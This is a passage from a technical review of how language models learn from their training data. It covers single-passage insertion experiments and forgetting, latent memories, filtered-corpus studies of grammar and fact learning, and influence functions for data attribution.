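| Minimum detectable effect at the end | 0.0249 | 0.0792 |

Fifty steps after the insertion, the gain was positive for both passages in all eight seeds. By the end, neither gain differed detectably from zero. How much this says about forgetting depends on the last row of the table. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment of a given size would usually detect, which here means with a probability of 80% at the 5% significance level. For eight pairs of runs it is

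$$\text{MDE} \approx 1.16\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the eight differences. Working backwards from the table, $s$ was about 0.022 for the pianist and 0.069 for the drummer at the end of training. Fifty steps after the insertion it had been only about 0.01 for both. The gains shrank while the noise grew, as the paired runs drifted apart.

For the pianist, the early gain is 1.6 times the final minimum detectable effect, so the experiment would very probably have detected it if it had lasted. The 95% confidence interval for the final gain, about −0.009 to 0.028, excludes the early gain of 0.039, so the model had lost at least part of what it learned, though perhaps not all.

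The result for the drummer is much weaker. Its early gain is about half the final minimum detectable effect, and the confidence interval, roughly −0.067 to 0.048, includes the early value, so the data are compatible with both complete forgetting and no forgetting. At this noise level, an 80% chance of detecting the early gain, if it had persisted in full, would require about 20 seeds.

Even the better of the two measurements could have missed an effect of a realistic size. Banaei and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.0221 nats per token from one exposure late in training, just below the pianist's threshold of 0.0249. They could detect it because they averaged over many documents.

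The altered runs drifted away from their unaltered twins in partly similar ways, so someone who compared each run only with its twin could easily have mistaken this drift for a lasting effect of the inserted passage. At the end of training, the largest difference from the twins, 0.0522 nats, was on a passage that the runs showing it had never trained on. This difference was statistically significant and had the same sign in all eight seeds.

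Fifty steps after the insertion, when the passage had its clearest effect, the weights of an altered run and its twin were less than 1% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds. By the end of training, they were 44% as far apart. The loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between two models' weights, reached only 3% of the barrier between seeds (0.148 against 4.93). Distance in weights is therefore a poor guide to what a model kept from a passage.

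Speck and Shepard registered one test in advance, of whether the barrier differed between the pianist and drummer runs. The difference was 0.0068, below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032, so they found no sign that the passage's subject affected the barrier. The clearest result came from exploratory measurements of the passages themselves. The study also covers only two prose passages, one small model and one moment very early in training.

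### How quickly facts fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found the same rise and fall in larger models and with many more passages. They wrote descriptions of fictional people, places and events, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the continued training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Some passages appeared once, others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and others appeared ten times in different words.

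Each passage came with three kinds of test. The first repeated a sentence from the passage and measured the log-probability of its last few words. The second did the same with a paraphrase of the sentence, and the third required the model to combine information from several sentences. After each insertion, the log-probability rose on all three tests and then declined. The rise was largest for the exact sentence and smallest for the combination. The gains on the paraphrase and combination tests show that even a single exposure taught the model something beyond the passage's wording.

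Chang and colleagues define the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak as

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability of the tested words. If it rises from −4.0 to −3.4 and later falls back to −3.9, the model has retained 0.1/0.6, or 17%, of the gain. They look for the peak within 50 steps of the last insertion, because their optimiser carries 90% of its running average of past gradients over to each new step. After 50 steps, an example's share of that average has fallen to $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5% of its original size. A test immediately after the insertion would miss part of the gain, and a test much later would miss what the model had already forgotten.

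The same calculation for Speck and Shepard's pianist gives 0.0095/0.0389, or 24% retained at the end of training. The confidence interval for the final gain alone is consistent with retention anywhere from zero to about 70%.

Forgetting followed a power law, so it was fast at first and then slowed. Ten identical copies produced a larger gain than ten paraphrases, but the models lost that gain faster. The two methods had reached a similar level 2,000 steps into the experiment. This fits Hubble's finding that varied wording can teach a fact better than repeated wording.

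The decline also suggests why models learn so little about rare facts. Gains accumulate if a fact comes up again before the previous gain has faded, but after a longer gap the model starts almost from zero. A larger corpus with the same number of mentions has longer gaps between them, which is another reason to think that forgetting contributes to dilution in Hubble.

Chang and colleagues found that later checkpoints gained no more from an insertion than earlier ones, whereas Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. These results may be compatible. Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint had trained on about 170 billion tokens, roughly as many as Huang and colleagues' latest, so the improvement may happen before that point. The two studies also used different measures. A better model starts with higher probabilities, so the same gain could be enough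 for it to complete a longer stretch without an error.

### Memories that seem to return

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, argue that models can retain some text they appear to have forgotten. They studied texts already in the training data of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B rather than inserting new ones. They selected texts that seemed to occur only once, and excluded simple repetitive patterns by dropping any text that a standard compression program could shorten by more than a fifth. At a series of later checkpoints, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of each text and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the actual next 64 tokens.

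The counts went up and down between checkpoints, but the average showed no trend over about 33,000 steps of Pythia's training. The model completed some texts badly at one checkpoint and almost perfectly at a later one, apparently without training on them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories.

They then tried to bring such memories back without further training. They made 200 copies of the earlier checkpoint, adding a small amount of random noise to every weight in each copy. The best of the 200 copies often produced something close to the original text when the text was one the model would later complete. The noise did not help with texts that the model never completed or had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered checkpoint did not recover the latent texts. Its loss on those texts was already unusually low, however, so loss can be evidence of a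 memory even when the model does not produce the text.

Without a counterfactual model, it is hard to be sure that these are memories of a single exposure. Duan and colleagues removed texts that shared a run of 30 tokens with another training text, but looser copies would have passed this filter. One of their examples is an automatic Spanish reply from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system. Such replies tend to recur in chat logs with small changes, so the model may have trained on other versions between the two checkpoints. They also chose texts because the model later completed them, which favours texts that are easy to reconstruct. A fairer comparison would apply the same selection to texts that the model never trained on.

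Hubble's timing experiment covers a similar stretch of training, and the number of times each text was inserted is known. After the first-quarter insertions ended, its models with 1 billion weights trained on another 75 billion tokens, compared with about 70 billion in the 33,000 steps that Duan and colleagues studied. Hubble's tests then no longer detected the inserted texts, even though some had appeared 256 times. These results are averages over groups of texts, so the tests could have missed a few individual texts that the models still remembered. Duan and colleagues also found that the model they studied had not memorised the vast majority of texts at either of two successive checkpoints.

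Latent memory is also unlikely to explain the missing gain in Speck and Shepard's experiment. They measured loss, where Duan and colleagues found traces of memories that did not appear in the output. For the pianist passage, they could rule out a trace as large as the early gain. To test whether memories from a single exposure return, researchers could insert many new passages once each, in randomly chosen runs, and check whether the loss on a few of them stays low long after the average gain has faded.

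## Removing or scrambling a whole pattern: constructions and facts

Thousands of different sentences can contain the same grammatical construction, so researchers can't learn much about how a model learned it by following one passage through training. Instead, they can delete every sentence in the corpus that contains the construction and train a new model from scratch on the remaining text. They compare this model with one trained on text that still includes the construction, adjusting the filtered corpus so that both models train on about the same amount of text. The test uses instances of the construction that neither model has trained on. *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) named this method filtered-corpus training. Others call it controlled rearing, after experiments that raise animals in restricted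 surroundings.

The deleted sentences are direct evidence for the pattern, and everything else in the corpus that helps a model learn it is indirect evidence. If the search found nearly every instance and the new model still handles the pattern, it must have learned the pattern from indirect evidence. A failure has more possible causes. The original model may have memorized the deleted sentences or used them to learn a general rule, or they may have been the only sentences in the corpus that contained certain words.

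### Learning "a beautiful five days" without examples

Misra and Mahowald deleted 2,448 instances of the construction in "a beautiful five days". They tested their models on 2,027 phrases that people had rated clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each phrase came with four damaged versions, which for "a beautiful five days" would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed only if it scored the good phrase above all four.

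The score of a phrase $C$ was

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\,\ln\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_u(C)}$$

where $|C|$ is the phrase's length in tokens, $p_m$ is the model's probability and $p_u$ is the probability based on word frequencies alone. Deleting text changes how often individual words occur, and dividing by $p_u$ stops that from affecting the comparison.

Pass rates averaged about 70% over three seeds with the construction in the corpus and 47% without it. Models that predict each word from only the previous one or three words never passed, so statistics about short word sequences cannot explain the result.

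Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin flips. But the four comparisons are not independent, because they all use the score of the same good phrase. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the good one first 20% of the time. The conclusion still holds with chance set at 20%, but models trained without the construction kept 54% of the full models' margin over chance, rather than 64%.

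None of the test phrases occurred in the corpus, so the 23 points lost in the removal measure how much the real examples helped the models to generalise, rather than recall of stored phrases. Even without those examples, the models gave low scores to phrases like "a blue five pencils", as people do, so the models had also learned restrictions on which adjectives fit.

The scrambled replacements test whether the rest of English supports this word order in particular. In one version of the corpus, every instance had the order "five beautiful a days". Models trained on it passed 37% of the tests on new phrases in that order, compared with 47% on the English order for models that had seen no examples of it. The models trained on the scrambled phrases also did better on the English order (about 43%) than on the order they had trained on.

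### Missed instances and related grammar

The 47% would mean little if the search had missed many instances. To check, Misra and Mahowald ran a very loose search for "a" or "an" followed later by a numeral and a plural noun, then read the results by hand. In the final set of sentences they checked, their stricter search had found 17 of 18 genuine instances, and the one it missed apparently contained a typo.

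They also simulated a search that overlooks 300 examples of a scrambled order, by changing 300 of the real instances to that order and leaving the others alone. Models trained on this corpus did almost no better on the scrambled order than before, so 300 missed examples seem to matter little.

This control has two weak points. English grammar gives a scrambled order less support, so a model might learn more from 300 real instances than from 300 scrambled ones. The sample of 18 sentences is also small, so a search that finds only 73% of instances could still find 17 of them. Such a search would have left about 900 instances in the corpus, three times as many as the control allowed for.

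If the models learned from related constructions, removing those along with the "a beautiful five days" construction itself should make the models perform worse. Misra and Mahowald tested this with several candidate constructions.

| Also removed | Utterances | Effect on the scores of new instances |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
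| The same, plus sentences like "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough text to make numerals as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random utterances unrelated to any of these | 571,874 | Small drop |

A plural quantity behaves like a single thing in "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time", as it does in "a beautiful five days". Removing sentences that treat quantities this way made new instances 36.5% less likely on average. The random removal took out as much text as the largest of the other removals, so the amount of missing text does not explain the drops.

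In the adjective result, part of what looks like knowledge of the construction may be a preference for adjectives over numerals after "a" or "an". Adjectives follow these articles about 14.6 times as often as numerals do in this corpus, which alone favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Even the simple model that uses only the three preceding words was sensitive to this difference. The preference would not help with the other damaged versions, such as "a beautiful days".

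Removing related constructions did much less damage when the real instances stayed in the corpus. This direct evidence could largely make up for the missing indirect evidence.

The variety of the instances mattered as well as their number. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 utterances into two halves, one with many different adjectives, numerals and nouns and one in which the same words recurred. Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new instances. Variety in the adjectives or the nouns alone also helped, while variety in the numerals made little difference.

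### Fifteen filters

Patil and colleagues applied the method to a much wider range of grammar. They made 15 filtered versions of a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens, each lacking a different pattern, and cut all versions to the same number of lines. They trained two kinds of network on each version and on the unfiltered text, using five seeds for each combination, for a total of 160 models.

The models were tested on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property tested, one correct and one incorrect. One pair is "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The filter for this test deleted every training sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase like "of lights". Sentences with such phrases elsewhere stayed in, so a model could still learn how the phrases work and apply the ordinary rule that a verb agrees with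 the main noun of its subject.

On the tests that a filter targeted, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 points for transformers, the design behind current language models, and by 5.4 points for LSTMs, an older design. After filtering, the transformers still averaged 68.8%. Guessing gives 50%, so they kept about four fifths of their margin over guessing.

A few filters lowered scores far more, and the architecture most affected varied. Removing subjects with prepositional phrases lowered LSTMs' scores by 23.2 points but transformers' by only 7.9. Another filter targeted words like "ever", which need a negative or similar context. Removing sentences in which such a word follows "only", as in "Only Bill would ever complain", lowered transformers' scores by 29.3 points and LSTMs' by 6.9. Whether indirect evidence is enough therefore depends on the architecture as well as the corpus.

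Many of the filters were narrow, which makes the small average drop less surprising. After the filter for "only", the corpus still contained "ever" in questions and after "not". The filter for sentences like "There are many lights" removed just five quantifiers and left others that behave the same way. These models had to extend a familiar rule to a new setting, which is easier than working out a construction unlike any others the model has seen.

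Accuracy also understates the effect of filtering. Patil and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair and found that filtering generally moved them closer together. A model trained on the filtered data could prefer the correct sentence much less strongly than the original model did and still be scored as correct.

For some filters, including one for phrases like "at least" and "at most", it wasn't obvious what the models could have learned from instead. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that this kind of removal shows that indirect evidence exists but not what it is. Misra and Mahowald could test particular candidates only because they had already thought of them.

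### Invented words

Insertion studies have found much less learning from indirect evidence. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), Oba, Oseki and colleagues inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia and trained small models on the text to fill in missing words. They tested whether a model had learned a property of an invented word, such as its gender, from up to 100 sentences.

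Suppose the test is to prefer "⟨wug⟩ has devoted herself" to "⟨wug⟩ has devoted himself", where ⟨wug⟩ stands for the invented word. The researchers compared three kinds of training sentence:

| Training sentence | Relation to the correct test sentence | Result across seven grammatical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| "⟨wug⟩ has devoted herself" | Identical | Models learned, at different speeds |
| "⟨wug⟩ is painting herself" | Same structure, different words | Models learned in about half of the patterns |
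| "⟨wug⟩ judges her work" | Different structure and words | Models mostly failed to learn |

Models could succeed with identical sentences by memorising them, so the other two rows matter more. In one case, the task was to learn that an invented verb takes an object, as in "some trees ⟨wug⟩ed the car", and more training sentences of the least direct kind made the models worse. These sentences had the form "every lion hunts what no prey can ⟨wug⟩", in which the object ("what") comes before the verb. The models came to prefer the incorrect "some trees ⟨wug⟩ed", which seems to be because they learned that nothing follows the new verb.

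These results conflict with the removal studies less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. Misra and Mahowald's models had the whole corpus to learn from and were tested on a new combination of familiar words, such as "a beautiful five days". Oba and colleagues' models had already learned the grammar but had to learn a property of an unfamiliar word from at most 100 sentences.

The invented words also gave models unusually little information. Each was a single arbitrary symbol with no ending, which kept the count of exposures exact but removed the clues that English words carry. Oba and colleagues also tried invented words that looked like English and took a plural "s". With no inserted sentences, models scored between 81% and 91% on three tests of agreement with these words, compared with 47% to 62% for the bare symbols. The models had learned from ordinary words what a final "s"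 means, and the main experiment had excluded this kind of indirect evidence.

### Four patterns in 5.6 billion tokens

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026), the largest removal study of grammar so far, reports much bigger drops in accuracy. The researchers removed four patterns from corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, mainly to check the accuracy of influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of training examples. The table gives accuracy on minimal pairs before and after each removal, where guessing would score 50%.

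| Pattern | Example | 68 million tokens | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 58.1 → 61.7 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 34.0 → 18.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| Questions with "which" | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 21.8 → 12.6 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |
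| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 91.7 → 68.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |

With the largest corpus, performance on three of the four patterns fell to about chance or below. Taken at face value, this suggests that models need direct evidence after all.

Before removal, the full model scored below chance on the questions with "which" at every size except the largest. The drop from 39.3% to 27.8% can't show that the model lost an ability, because it had not shown one. Even with 5.6 billion tokens, its score before removal was only 8.7 points above chance.

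Grammatical searches had worked badly on two of the patterns, reflexives and words like "anymore", so Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that contained those word forms. A model that has never trained on "himself" or "herself" has little basis for choosing between them, however well it has learned the rest of English. The result is closer to Oba and colleagues' experiment with bare symbols than to Misra and Mahowald's. Patil and colleagues' filters removed reflexives only in particular contexts, and at least one of these filters, which concerned the choice between forms like "she" and "herself", had no effect on either kind of network.

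The result for words like "anymore" also depends on the scoring. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the total log-probabilities of the two sentences, which favours the shorter one, and the correct sentence is usually longer because it contains an extra word such as "not". When they divided each total by the sentence's length, accuracy with the largest corpus fell only from 99% to 91%.

The 91% is suspicious because the model had not trained on these words and could hardly have known that they need a "not". Averaging over length probably favours the longer sentence for reasons unrelated to the rule. Neither scoring method has a true chance level of 50%, so comparing the two models is more informative than either score alone. The comparison shows a loss of 32 points with one method and 8 with the other.

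The remaining two filters searched for grammatical structure and left the words themselves in the training data. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "there" found 78% of the instances. The pattern is common, so the model may have learned it from the 22% that the filter missed, which would explain why accuracy stayed above 90%. The filter for questions with "which" found only 62%, yet accuracy fell by 14 points. This drop is the study's best evidence that a model needed direct examples of a construction whose words it knew.

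But each result comes from a single seed, and the two models trained on their data in different orders. The results on reflexives give some idea of the noise. After the removal, the model trained on the largest corpus failed 354 pairs that the full model had passed, but it also passed 103 that the full model had failed. Better grammar is an unlikely explanation for those 103, so much of the change on individual sentences is probably unrelated to the removal.

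### Using removal to separate two explanations

Removing a pattern's supporting evidence can also help researchers choose between rival theories of how the pattern is learned, if they delete the evidence that should matter under each theory. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, September 2026) applies this method to an old question about how children learn language. English speakers say "Dad boiled the water" but not "Tom laughed me". Adults rarely correct such errors systematically, so it is unclear how children learn to avoid them.

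One theory, preemption, is that children learn to avoid the error "Tom laughed me" by hearing "Tom made me laugh" in situations where the error would have been a natural alternative. The other, entrenchment, is that every ordinary use of "laugh", including "she laughed", counts as evidence against the error. The two are hard to separate in studies of natural speech because sentences like "Tom made me laugh" are also uses of "laugh", so both theories predict that a child who hears more of them will make fewer errors.

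Wang and colleagues distinguished between the theories with two deletions of equal size. Their corpus of conversations between children and caregivers contained 1,781 uses of "laugh" as a verb, 99 of them in sentences like "Tom made me laugh". They deleted these 99 sentences from one copy of the corpus and 99 other uses of the verb from another, so "laugh" was equally frequent in both copies and only the kind of sentence removed differed. They repeated this for five more verbs and trained five models on each version.

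For most of the six verbs, models trained without sentences like "Tom made me laugh" assigned a lower probability to errors like "Tom laughed me". If preemption were occurring, removing those sentences should have raised that probability. The sentences had, if anything, made the errors more acceptable.

A likely reason is that many verbs allow both forms, such as "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". A model could learn from these verbs that the two forms go together and extend the link to "laugh". Two further results fit this account. When a model trained on a batch that contained one of these sentences, its losses on the two forms tended to move in the same direction. And when Wang and colleagues deleted all 7,452 sentences of this type, for every verb at once, the models did assign the errors slightly higher probability than when other text was missing, because they had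 nothing left to link the two forms.

Wang and colleagues measured the model's loss on errors like "Tom laughed me" alone, rather than how strongly the model prefers "Tom made me laugh". Deleting sentences like "Tom made me laugh" makes that form less likely, so the preference would shrink even if the error remained just as unlikely. They argue that an earlier study that measured this preference could have appeared to find preemption where there was none.

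The experiment is evidence against preemption for individual verbs in these models, but it doesn't establish entrenchment. That would require comparing models trained with and without the other uses of "laugh" and showing that those uses suppress the error. The models also learned only from text, whereas children can see what is happening when someone speaks, and this context may make one sentence a natural alternative to another.

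### Removing facts

The rest of a corpus usually contains much less evidence about a removed fact than about a removed construction. The rules of English don't determine where Albert Einstein died, for example, so removing every mention of his death in Princeton should almost entirely prevent a model from learning that fact.

Earlier work supports this. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy on a question correlates strongly with how often the relevant names occur together in its training data, and Elazar and colleagues (2023) showed that the connection is causal. The correlation alone would not establish causation, because famous people and places differ from obscure ones in many other ways. In retraining experiments, two teams, including Nadkarni and colleagues, found that removing or anonymising names suppressed the learning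 of facts. But Nadkarni and colleagues also found that the effect of removing sentences in which two names occur together did not fully explain how models learn the fact that connects them.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on a benchmark in which the model chooses among 5 to 60 possible answers. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. They deleted every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact the full model had learned. They also deleted sentences that mentioned one of the names alone, unless that name occurred in at least 30,000 sentences, as "France" would. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points in a general corpus (from 18.8% to 15.1%) and 3.2 points in Wikipedia (from 20.5% to 17.3%).

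These small drops understate the change, as the counts behind them show.

| | General corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned by the full model | 113 | 659 |
| Of these, lost after the removal | 52 | 261 |
| Answered correctly only by the new model | 30 | 158 |

The new models lost 46% and 40% of the facts that the full models had learned. The overall drop is only 3 to 4 points because most of the facts tested were ones the full models had never learned. Sindlinger and colleagues had no reason to delete the evidence for those, and the new models' small gain on them offset part of the loss.

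The 40% and 46% probably overstate the effect. The researchers selected the facts because one model had answered them correctly, and a second model trained on the same data in a different order would also have missed some. If the gains in the table reflect this kind of variation, a second model trained on the unaltered data would have lost about as many facts as it gained. Subtracting the gains from the losses leaves 103 of the 659 Wikipedia facts (16%) and 22 of the 113 in the general corpus (19%).

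Sindlinger and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the gains. Deleting mentions of Warsaw, for example, would make the model less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to answer Prague. To the extent that this is right, less of the loss is due to chance and the true effect is closer to the higher figures. Training a second model on the full data would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

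By either estimate, more than half of the learned facts survived the removal.

### Why facts survive

The first possibility is that the search missed sentences that convey the fact. A text can introduce Einstein in one sentence and say "he died in Princeton" in the next. A search for his name misses the second sentence, but a program that works out what words like "he" refer to, like the one Gottesman and colleagues used, can catch it.

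In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a fact these leftovers carry. They continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had removed 500 facts to different degrees, then tested it in Persian with five-option multiple-choice questions. In the harder version, the wrong answers were similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. In the easier version, the researchers picked the wrong answers at random from answers to the same kind of question.

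| Persian training data | Text removed | Accuracy, similar options | Accuracy, random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| None (the English model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

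When the options were similar, training on Persian raised accuracy 20.6 points above the English model's. Removing the sentences that mention both names eliminated about a third of that gain, and removing every mention of the subject eliminated about two thirds. Deleting a comparable amount of unrelated text did not reduce the gain, so the losses came from the content of the removed sentences.

The gap between 40.0% and 32.4% is the best available measure of what a search for pairs of names misses. Knowledge carried over from English cannot easily explain the gap, since both models had the same English training. The gap also appears among facts that the models got wrong in English. For those facts, accuracy was 30.1% when only the shared sentences were missing and 24.4% when every mention of the subject was missing. The second figure is almost the same as the English model's 24.1%. Oji and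 colleagues think the models learned the facts from neighbouring sentences.

They also replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that named the subject but gave no relevant facts, which lowered accuracy further, to 28.0%. Knowing only the name in Persian did not help the model use what it had learned in English. The replacements were repetitive, which may also have reduced accuracy.

The second explanation is that the model guesses. Even if it knows nothing about a person, it can choose a city that is often the right answer or one that suits the person's name. Random options make this easier, because an Iranian city stands out among cities from around the world. When Oji and colleagues removed every mention of the subject, accuracy was still 10 points higher with random options than with similar ones.

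Guessing probably also accounts for some of the facts that survived in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment. They put the chance level at or below 0.1%, assuming that a model guesses independently for each of the three phrasings. But a model that favours one answer would tend to give it all three times. With an average of about 32 options, even an arbitrary favourite would be right about 3% of the time, and a common answer would be right more often. Their selection of facts makes this worse, because if the full model got a fact right only by favouring a common answer, the new model is likely to favour the same answer, and the fact will appear to have survived.

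A model may also infer a fact from related ones, as it infers a rare construction from more common ones. *From Data to Knowledge* found that models could answer some questions even when the two names never occurred together in a matched sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the study attributes this partly to related facts and partly to the frequency of the possible answers. The language a person speaks is often easy to infer from their nationality, but their place of death is much harder. Comparing different kinds of fact would therefore help to show how much inference contributes.

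In Oji and colleagues' experiment, the models could also transfer facts from English. After every Persian mention of the subject was removed, the model answered 39.9% of the questions it had got right in English, compared with 27.5% for the model without Persian training. Transfer depended heavily on how common the subject was in the English data. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy was close to that of a model with no Persian training.

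Missed mentions have the strongest experimental support of these explanations, because removing more of them lowered accuracy while the rest of the design stayed the same. The evidence for guessing is nearly as direct. Inference from related facts is plausible, but none of these removals isolates its effect.

Even a clear drop in accuracy can be hard to interpret. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that models easily learn which words occur together instead of the relation between them. A model might associate Einstein with Princeton without having learned that he died there. Deleting the sentences that contain both names would break that association and lower the model's score on a multiple-choice test, even though it never knew the fact.

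Invented facts avoid several of these problems because the existing training data can't contain or imply them. For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated realistic documents about fictional events, along with questions about the documents. They then had a strong language model try to answer each question without the documents, and used only the questions it could not answer in their multiple-choice tests. This removes many of the questions a model could answer by guessing. Invented facts can't show how a model learned the real facts it already knows, which still requires finding and removing the text it learned them from.

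## Estimating the counterfactual without retraining

Retraining measures the effect of an already chosen change, but it is a poor way to find which changes are worth testing. Testing each sentence separately in a corpus of 2.4 million sentences would take at least 2.4 million training runs.

Estimating every sentence's effect with little compute would let researchers rank the whole corpus and then retrain without the highest-ranked sentences. They can derive such estimates from the gradients of a trained model, from a regression across many training runs on random subsets of the corpus, or from a simulation of the training run.

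### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point were missing. Suppose training finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Deleting example $k$ changes that average slightly, so the minimum moves slightly too. The influence function uses the slope and curvature of the loss at $\theta^*$ to predict the move, and from it the change in the loss on a test text $q$:

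$$\theta^*_{-k} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k$$

$$\ell_q(\theta^*_{-k}) - \ell_q(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla \ell_q^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k$$

The second formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla \ell_k$ is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss on the training example fastest. Training on the example moved the weights in the opposite direction, so deleting it shifts them along the gradient. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the shift in directions where the loss curves sharply and enlarges it where the loss is flatter. Finally, $\nabla \ell_q$ converts the shift into a change in the loss on the test text. A positive result means that deleting the example would raise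 this loss, so the example had been helping.

A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how the formula works. The model is trained on five numbers, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and its loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. Training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 6. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 6 − 10 = −4 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting the 10 will change $\theta$ by −4/5 = −0.8. The mean of the other four numbers is 5, so the true change is −1. With 1,000 numbers, the prediction would be off by 0.1%.

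For a language model, the main obstacle is the size of $H$. A model with 124 million weights has a Hessian with about 15 quadrillion entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. Researchers replace it with a simpler matrix. EK-FAC, a common choice, approximates the curvature separately for each layer, using small matrices that are easy to invert. Other methods first compress the gradients. The crudest method leaves out the curvature and compares the two gradients directly.

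### What the formula computes in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that deleting one example is a small enough change for a straight-line approximation. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions, because their loss has many minima and developers often stop training before the model reaches any of them.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues found that three differences cause most of the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining. First, retraining starts from new random weights, whereas the formula starts from the finished model. Second, researchers add a damping term to make $H$ invertible, which keeps the estimated weights close to the old ones. Third, if the original model had not converged, some of the change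 from retraining comes from training for longer rather than from the missing example. In most networks, the errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inversion were at least ten times smaller than the mismatch from these three differences.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula fairly accurately estimates what they call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of retraining. This function describes the result of adjusting the finished model to fit one training example less well, while penalising any change in its weights and in its predictions on the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models.

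A high influence score for the enzyme sentence would therefore mean that making the finished model worse at that training sentence, while changing as little else as possible, would also make its completion worse. It would not mean that a model trained without the sentence would fail to produce the completion, and an earlier checkpoint showed that such a model could succeed.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive influence functions in another way, without assuming a single minimum. They begin with unrolled differentiation, which follows a real training run and tracks how the weights would have differed if example $k$ had counted slightly less. If $r_t$ is this sensitivity at step $t$, then

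$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta}{B} \nabla \ell_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the batch size and $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. The last term applies only when the batch contains the example. So the sensitivity gets a push each time the model trains on the example, and other training then wears it away in directions where the loss curves upwards. If the curvature stayed constant and the example kept coming back, the two effects would eventually balance, on average, at $r = \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k$. This is the influence function again.

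Language models train on most of their data only once, so this balance cannot form. An example's remaining effect should then depend on how much training follows it, as Hubble's timing experiments showed. The influence function has no term for timing. Two identical passages have the same gradient at the final checkpoint, so they get the same score even if the model trained on one at the start of the run and the other at the end.

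Influence functions can also undervalue redundant examples. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence* that these methods split credit evenly among examples that carry the same information. A hundred examples that teach something essential can therefore all rank below one that teaches something minor but unique.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the best-known result from large models, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical response, but the influence of any single sequence was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. Anthropic concluded that the models were not reciting individual examples. Learning structure shared across many examples would produce this pattern, but so would memorising a passage from many near-duplicates,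 each with a small share of the influence.

### Datamodels

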